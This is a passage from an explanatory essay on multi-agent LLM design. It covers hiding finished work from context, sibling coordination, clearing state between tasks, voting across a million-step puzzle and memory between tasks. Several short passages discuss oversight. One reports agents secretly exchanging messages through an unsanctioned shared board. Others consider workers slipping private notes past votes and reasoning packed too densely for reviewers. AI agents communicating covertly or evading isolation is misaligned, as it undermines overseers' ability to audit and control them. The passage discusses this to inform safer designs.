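| AgentDiet, which trims old text | 36.5% | 12 | 1,035 | 92,800 | $1,099 |
| Context Folding, one level of subtasks | 37.1% | 13 | 765 | 87,300 | $596 |
| Recursive subagents | 42.4% | 17 | 2,140 | 65,300 | $1,750 |
| Spine | 42.6% | 19 | 641 | 72,300 | $461 |

The last two rows help separate the benefit of hiding finished work from the cost of using more agents. Both methods hide finished work at every level and score almost the same, but giving every subtask to a separate agent cost 3.8 times as much. It took 32,650 model requests, about three quarters of them from child agents, compared with 8,792 for Spine. In one update, the parent agent tried fourteen times to create a child and made twelve calls just to wait for results.

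Shorter contexts alone don't explain the higher scores. AgentDiet and Context Folding also cut the average input by about 30%, yet neither beat Codex. In one run, AgentDiet reduced the agent's notes on nine source files from 11,700 tokens to 1,600 while the agent still needed them, and the agent reread seven of the files. It seems to matter whether the deleted text belongs to finished or unfinished work. The score differences are small, though, and a gap of five updates out of 98 could be due to chance.

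An ablation on three of the projects, with three runs for each version, gives somewhat better evidence. Xiang and colleagues limited Spine to one level of subtasks, so steps that would have formed a nested subtask stayed visible to everything that followed in the same subtask. Scores fell from 36.4% to 28.6%, from 72.4% to 66.8%, and from 33.7% to 27.4%. This comes close to testing how much of an earlier subtask's working a later one should see, but the average input also grew by between 26% and 40%. The drop could come from distracting content, greater length, or both.

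Spine's saving has a drawback for oversight. If the parent's context contains a misleading sentence, Spine's single agent keeps it in view during every subtask, whereas a separate child that sees only its question can't read it. Spine also hides only messages, and its subtasks all work on the same files, so a later subtask can read whatever an earlier one wrote there.

### What siblings fail to tell each other

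In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice about dividing work among agents. One piece was *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin. Its main example is a request to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. The worker assigned the background misunderstands and makes scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the worker assigned the bird makes one that moves wrongly.

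Giving both workers the full history of the request should prevent the misunderstanding. But the bird and the background may still have different visual styles, because neither worker can see what the other chooses. Yan sums this up as "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." He recommends a single agent that works through the task in order, with a model to summarize its history if it grows too long.

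Document reading can produce the same conflict. Suppose branch B reports that the goods were 15 days late, counting calendar days, and branch C finds that a port strike excuses 11 days, counting working days. The root subtracts 11 from 15 and concludes that the supplier was four days late without excuse. But 11 working days can span 15 calendar days, in which case the strike excused the whole delay. A reviewer who checked each branch separately would approve both, because neither made a mistake. A schema that requires calendar days from both branches prevents the error, whereas inherited context doesn't help if the root never chose a unit.

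The day after Yan's post, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends subagents to look for information. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic also reported that single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra computation, since a multi-agent run typically uses nearly four times the tokens of a single-agent run.

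The two companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Anthropic's subagents gather information, while the workers in Yan's example each build part of one product. Yan had also approved of Claude Code using its subagents mainly to answer questions, not to write code. Search results can be used together even if the subagents that found them worked differently, because they don't have to fit together as the parts of a game do.

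Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, revised his advice ten months later. Cognition now uses several agents, but normally only one makes changes while the others contribute advice or criticism. How much context the others should see depends on their job. Yan reports that a code reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each of Devin's changes, and about 58% of them are severe. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the writer's context, so his evidence for a fresh reviewer is no stronger than Song's small experiment. When a model requests advice from a stronger one, Cognition found it better to pass on a copy of the whole context, because the weaker model may not identify the parts that matter.

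Yan says we don't yet know how a child should report a discovery that should change its siblings' work. Cognition's manager agents can start and coordinate children, but by default the children don't send messages for the manager to pass on. Managers also tend to act as if their children had context that only the manager has seen. Yan's explanation is that models haven't been trained in settings that required this kind of communication.

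The new definition of delivery in the buyer's change request (document 9) is a discovery of this kind, because only branch C reads that document. The reader of document 9 could flag the change with a yes-or-no answer, as in the two-pass reading, and the root could then ask branch B a new question. This takes at least one extra round, and it depends on the reader recognising that the new definition matters to a branch whose documents it can't see.

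### Does it help if siblings can talk?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five agent arrangements in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of arrangement, model and test, keeping the tools, instructions and cap on total reasoning steps the same. The most capable of the nine models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

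| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Error amplification in the run | Overhead compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Nobody | 1.0 | 0% |
| Independent | Nobody; a final step joins the answers without checking them | 17.2 | 58% |
| Centralized | A lead agent and each of the others | 4.4 | 285% |
| Hybrid | The same, plus some messages between the others | 5.1 | 515% |
| Decentralized | Every agent and every other | 7.8 | 263% |

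The third column gives an estimate, based on token records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, so 17.2 doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent agents completed 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents 46.6%, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often. After Kim and colleagues controlled for their other measures of coordination, error amplification didn't predict success.

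Siblings are isolated from each other in both the independent and the centralized arrangements, so the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 does not show that isolation spreads errors. The main difference is that a lead agent checks the centralized results before combining them. This supports having a parent review its children's answers, which subtree scope allows.

Comparing the centralized and hybrid arrangements comes closer to changing only what siblings can see, because the hybrid one keeps the lead agent and adds messages between the others:

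| Test | One agent | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

Messages between siblings helped on PlanCraft, slightly hurt on Finance Agent, and made no clear difference on SWE-bench Verified, where each combination was tested on only 20 tasks. They also raised the overhead from 285% to 515%. The comparison is imperfect because agents that send more messages also read longer contexts and have less of their budget left for the task. Results from another test, Workbench, don't resolve the question because Kim and colleagues give two incompatible scores for the hybrid arrangement.

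The structure of the task mattered much more than messages between siblings. In Finance Agent, one worker can study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, with little need to consult each other. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The centralized system split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting agent had any real work to do. Messages between siblings recovered some of the loss, but one agent working alone still did far better.

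In the contract dispute, twelve readers can extract dates and terms without consulting each other, but deciding whether the delivery was late requires reading three documents together. If a designer splits that decision among three branches, they will need to exchange messages to make up for the split. Giving all three documents to one worker would be better.

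## What is lost when state is cleared between tasks?

Clearing separates earlier work from later work, unlike subtree scope, which separates workers in different branches of the same task. Suppose the buyer brings a second dispute against the same supplier. Workers with notes from the first dispute may know that this supplier writes the day first, which could settle an unclear date at once, but they may also expect another breach. Clearing the notes removes that prejudice along with the useful fact about the date format.

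### When to clear

The orchestrator can clear after every step, after every subtask or after every whole task.

| Clear after | What the next worker starts with | Example from the contract dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | The question and the current state of the work | A reader looking for a second date sees the first date it found, but not how it found it |
| Every subtask | The results of finished subtasks | The root sees that the goods arrived on 2 March, but not the reader's working |
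| Every whole task | The new task only | The second dispute starts with nothing from the first |

*OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that splits a long request into an ordered list of subtasks and clears its context after each one. Each subtask starts with the accumulated state of the whole task but without the full record of earlier reasoning and tool calls. This keeps contexts short, but later subtasks still depend on earlier ones.

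To prevent anything from carrying over between tasks, a system has to clear its state after each whole task. Clearing more often doesn't guarantee this, because an orchestrator could discard the reasoning after every step and still keep the same notes file for years.

### What has to go

Closing a conversation removes only one of the things that can carry over.

| What may remain | How it could reach the second dispute | Remedy |
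|---|---|---|
| Context | Branch A's conversation stays open | Start every worker with a new context |
| Files | A draft report stays in the working folder | Start each task on a fresh copy of the machine |
| Stored memories | A note calls the supplier unreliable | Start each task with an empty memory |
| Caches | The cache still holds an answer about the order of dates | Empty the cache, or add the task's name to every lookup |
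| Live sessions | A browser is still logged in to the supplier's website | End every session and running program |
| Changes to the outside world | The supplier answers an e-mail that a worker sent during the first dispute | Limit such actions beforehand, because deletion can't undo them |
| Model weights | The developer has trained the model on records of the first dispute | Go back to the earlier weights |

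An exact answer cache does little harm if the workers are deterministic. If their answers can vary between runs, the cache reuses the first dispute's answer in the second, including any mistake in it.

*Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use* (2026) separates live state, such as logins, open tabs, half-filled forms and running processes, from information that workers pass on as text. In its design, a virtual machine can inherit live state from at most one other machine, but any number of workers can receive the same text. Live state is harder to review than text, because a reviewer can read the text but would have to examine a whole machine to find out what live state it holds.

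The test for carry-over compares only the context each worker starts with, so it can miss a change in the weights, which alters only what the worker writes. A tester should therefore also compare hashes of the weights.

The orchestrator can clear state between tasks and still keep a complete record for reviewers, as long as no worker can read that record. Designers also have to check for shared storage they didn't mean to provide. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned shared board.

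### A million steps, with clearing after each one

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, cleared state after every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, so their 20 disks needed 1,048,575. In earlier tests they cite, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

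Each worker made one move. Its context held a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position. The orchestrator put both into the next worker's question, so state was passed along in the questions, as in Hubinger's chain.

Because each step is so small, the orchestrator can afford to ask for it several times:

1. It sends the same question to at least three workers.
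2. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It counts matching replies, and asks more workers until one answer leads every other by three votes.

Let *p* be the probability that a usable reply is right, and let *k* be the required lead. In the worst case, all wrong replies agree with one another. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

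The chance of getting every step right is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. If one reply in a thousand is wrong, the formula gives:

| Required lead | Chance of making all 1,048,575 moves without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 (the first reply wins) | Practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write long reasoning before it answers. Their system made more than three million calls and solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

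Most of the extra cost comes from asking three workers instead of one. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps. Giving each worker more moves is far more expensive, because two replies then match only if every move matches. If each worker makes *m* moves and each move has probability *p* of being correct, the cost of a vote per move rises by a factor of 1/*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>. With one error per thousand moves, that factor is 2.7 when each worker makes 1,000 moves and about 22,000 when each makes 10,000. The small steps also allowed a cheap model to do the work. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

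The formula assumes that errors are independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both, but in the full run a few steps were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding long and badly formatted replies reduced the number of steps where the first two replies were both wrong. Voting can't easily correct shared errors of this kind.

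*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the experiment as support for the general principle that small steps with cross-checks can keep the error rate of a long task near zero. But its theory is about checks that never approve a false claim, and a majority vote can approve one.

### Why the puzzle suits this method

Each of the puzzle's 20 disks is on one of three pegs, and the size rule fixes their order on each peg. That gives 3<sup>20</sup> possible positions, so the state fits in 32 bits. Under the strategy in the prompt, the right move depends only on the position and the previous move, so nothing else in the history could have helped.

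In the puzzle, it was also clear from the start what belonged in the state. In the contract dispute, a designer who passes on only dates and deadlines will drop the new definition of delivery in the buyer's change request. The puzzle's workers were also given a strategy, and every step had one right answer in a format that a program could compare, whereas two readers of a contract might word the same finding differently.

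Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and they tested only carrying one out. In a preliminary version, some agents propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals, with results on multiplying large numbers that they call promising. They leave open how many important problems can be split into steps this small.

They also argue that narrow steps would make AI systems easier to audit and make collusion harder. The experiment gives some support for this. The vote covers the new position as well as the move, so one worker can't slip a private note into the next question unless enough other workers write the same note. Copies of one model might do that, but they would have only about 32 bits for the note.

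### Reasoning with a short carry-over

If nobody can list the state beforehand, the model can decide for itself what to keep. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems while it repeatedly lost most of its own reasoning. The name comes from Markov processes, whose next step depends only on their present state. Their method works as follows:

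1. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. The software clears the context. The new one contains the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning (which may include a plan) and the last 4,000.
3. The model adds up to 4,000 tokens, and the software clears again.

After five rounds, the model can have written 24,000 tokens of reasoning without ever seeing more than about 8,000 at once. The software also has to discard the calculations the server stored for the 4,000 tokens it keeps. Those calculations depend on all the earlier text, so reusing them would let deleted text influence what the model writes next.

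The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher on three sets of competition problems than the same model trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. On science questions and programming problems, it did as well or slightly better. It also kept improving when allowed to reason for up to 128,000 tokens, while the other model levelled off near the length used in training.

Clearing also reduces the computation needed for long reasoning. Without clearing, the work of relating each token to all earlier ones grows with the square of the reasoning's length. If clearing keeps each context to a fixed size, the work grows only in proportion to the total length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model to reason for an average of 96,000 tokens would take seven months on one H100 processor with clearing and 27 months without it. Below about 32,000 tokens, their method can be slower.

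Accuracy falls when the carry-over is too small for the task. With contexts of 2,000 tokens, half of each carried over, the model was less accurate throughout training. Aghajohari and colleagues also tried the method on two larger models without retraining them. Both did about as well as with ordinary reasoning on 7×7 crosswords, but worse on 14×14 ones, where the solver has to remember many words it has already filled in. The researchers accept that the method couldn't find facts scattered through a long text.

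This is a weak form of isolation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 4,000-token carry-over can hold about 66,000 bits, compared with 32 for the disks. A reviewer can read all of it, but it is about ten textbook pages at every boundary, and the model wrote it for its own use. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that training may teach a model to pack broader ideas into fewer tokens, which would help the model but could make the carry-over harder for a person to follow.

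### Clearing the reasoning but keeping the record

A designer can instead delete a worker's reasoning and keep the record of events. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this with an agent that must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. From time to time, a background job locks or unlocks a file and announces which file it changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent can always work this out from the history of announcements and commands, which stayed in its context throughout.

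The experiment used episodes of eight turns and two small models. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule about locks in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 15.2%. When the models reasoned before each command, the rates fell to 1.4–2.3% for Qwen3-8B and 3.4–4.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, whether or not the software deleted earlier reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning at each turn lowered the rate by 20.9 percentage points, while keeping old reasoning lowered it by only 0.5, which could be chance.

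The result changed in longer episodes. Over sixteen turns, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 4.6% of attempts when its earlier reasoning was deleted and in 1.7% when all of it was kept. Keeping old reasoning also helped when the models had to act without thinking first. In 400 decisions taken from earlier runs, it cut Qwen3.5-9B's violations from 39 to 5.

Notes did harm when they went out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 situations in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then had a background job lock it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases with its notes in view and in 10 without them. Fresh reasoning made the agent respond more to the change, but with the notes in view it still moved the file in 21 cases.

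A correct summary also helped less than reasoning. On another set of saved histories, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts when it acted without reasoning. An accurate table of every file's setting reduced this to 32%, and the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%. A worker that receives only the current state may therefore still need to reason about it before acting.

The agents also tended to follow whatever reasoning they were given. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B reasoning written for a history in which a file was unlocked, although the model's own history showed it was locked. The model moved the file in 43 of 114 cases, and in none when it used its own reasoning. The experiment put the foreign reasoning where the agent's current thoughts would be, so ordinary notes may influence an agent less. Even so, the result gives designers a reason to pass on recorded events instead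 of another worker's reasoning.

These results depend on keeping the full history of events, which is in effect an append-only log that workers can't add opinions to. Mouseli and Moayedi warn that old reasoning may matter more if software also removes or summarizes those events. Both models were small and came from the same developer.

### What memory between tasks is worth

Clearing state after whole tasks also prevents agents from learning from experience. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) measured how much experience can help. It tested three models on each of three benchmarks, ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (shopping tasks) and ScienceWorld (elementary science tasks in a simulated world), for a total of nine combinations. The models' weights never changed. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, storing something after each task, and then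 attempted separate test tasks.

| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success on test tasks | Combinations in which it beat no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | – |
| Records of its attempts and their outcomes | 53.5% | 9 of 9 |
| Rules and lessons drawn from those records | 49.0% | 9 of 9 |
| Both | 49.3% | 8 of 9 |
| Records, with new guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% | 9 of 9 |

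Almost every kind of memory helped, despite the paper's title. Clearing everything would have lowered these agents' success by about 13 percentage points compared with keeping plain records, and by about 19 compared with the best method. The gain was sometimes much larger: with Gemma-4-31B, plain records raised success on ALFWorld from 72.7% to 96.0%, cutting failures to about a seventh.

Good lessons also helped in a separate test on 30 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Another model wrote useful and faulty versions of skills for these tasks in advance. The agent completed 23% of the tasks without skills and 40% with the useful ones.

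The practice tasks closely resembled the test tasks. An agent that has learned to pick up an egg before heating it can use that lesson with a potato. Contract disputes may have less in common, though a buyer with many cases about late deliveries could expect some benefit.

A designer can get this kind of benefit without letting one customer's case affect another's. Wang and colleagues froze all memories before the test tasks began, so the agents could read them but nothing from one test task could reach the next. A company could likewise build a memory from practice cases, have people check it, and give it to every real case as a read-only input. Any mistake in it would reach every case, and workers would no longer improve with each case they finished. But the experiment suggests that much of the benefit can remain, because all the gains in the table came from frozen memories.

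### How stored lessons can repeat a mistake

Memory can also preserve errors. Suppose a worker wrongly concludes that this supplier's stamps put the month first and stores that as a rule. In the next dispute, another worker follows the rule and misreads a receipt. The record of that dispute then goes into memory, and a third worker may infer the same false rule from it, even if someone has deleted the original. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

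Their best method keeps the records but never stores the lessons. Before each task, the agent may write guidance from records of similar attempts, and the software deletes the guidance afterwards. To test the value of deletion, they also ran a version that stored the guidance for later tasks:

| Model and test | No memory | Guidance stored for later tasks | Guidance discarded after each task |
|---|---|---|---|
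| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

For Llama-4-Scout, storing the guidance removed nearly all the benefit of memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next still gained a good deal from memory, but gained more when it discarded the guidance. ExpeL, an older method that stores lessons, had similarly mixed results on ALFWorld, cutting Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 29.3% to 7.2% and raising Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4% to 88.0%. Weaker models may draw worse lessons, but the experiments don't establish why the results differ.

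These results also don't show that repeated errors caused the losses. Wang and colleagues flagged stored lessons that were associated with lower success when used. In most of the six cases examined, new lessons drawn from work that used flagged lessons were flagged more often themselves. But the same pattern would appear if an agent retrieved certain lessons mainly for hard tasks, which may have happened, and the published figures don't include group sizes. In the AppWorld test, the faulty skills lowered success only from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one task.

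When GPT-5.5 vetted each new lesson before it was stored, an agent that kept only lessons improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on WebShop. But adding the vetted lessons to the best method reduced its score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Even the best method breaks the no-carry-over property, because later workers read records of earlier tasks, and those records reflect the guidance the agent had at the time. Its success shows that clearing interpretations while keeping evidence can improve performance, as Mouseli and Moayedi also found within a single task.

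### A worker that reports and leaves

Some sceptics of factored cognition compare a worker to a colleague who comes to a meeting, reads out a report and leaves. A colleague who stayed might say nothing for an hour, then object when somebody proposed an idea that had failed the week before. On this view, much of human understanding consists of knowledge that goes unused until something makes it relevant, and a worker that has already gone can't notice when that happens.

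In the contract dispute, the reader of the buyer's change request (document 9) has stopped by the time the root compares the dates, so it can't point out the new definition of delivery.

After a worker's state is cleared, the orchestrator can still give a new worker a better question, because the document remains in the frozen input. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that allows this. A manager model divides the task among subagents and copies relevant files from those that finish. After each result, it can revise the rest of the plan, up to a fixed number of times. The manager can follow up on what a subagent reported even if that subagent is no longer active.

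But a manager that has not received the new definition has no reason to return to document 9 and ask about it. The colleague in the meeting, by contrast, has the knowledge, recognises that it matters and speaks up without being asked.

The orchestrator can partly make up for this loss by checking the root's assumptions against every document. Before the root gives its verdict, it lists the assumptions behind its draft, including that delivery means arrival at the warehouse. The orchestrator then starts twelve new readers, and each checks whether one document contradicts anything on the list. The reader of document 9 should now return a yes. This adds twelve calls to the original sixteen, and each reader's task is still easy to review. The readers see earlier workers' conclusions only through the fixed list, and each returns a yes or no and a line number. With a thousand documents and five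 drafts, the same check would take 5,000 calls. It would also miss a contradiction that appears only when someone reads two documents together.

Asking again works less well when a worker learned something by trying it. If an agent spends an hour finding that a software repair fails, no document contains that result, so a new worker would have to repeat the attempt. The agent could write down everything it learned, but a later worker would then receive long notes. A short list of failed attempts may be enough if their outcomes are easy to state. If later steps repeatedly need details that nobody can summarize in advance, keeping the work in one context until it is finished may be better. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) likewise recommends delegating only where the dependencies between parts of a task allow it, and warns that splitting a task can produce failures that are harder to audit.
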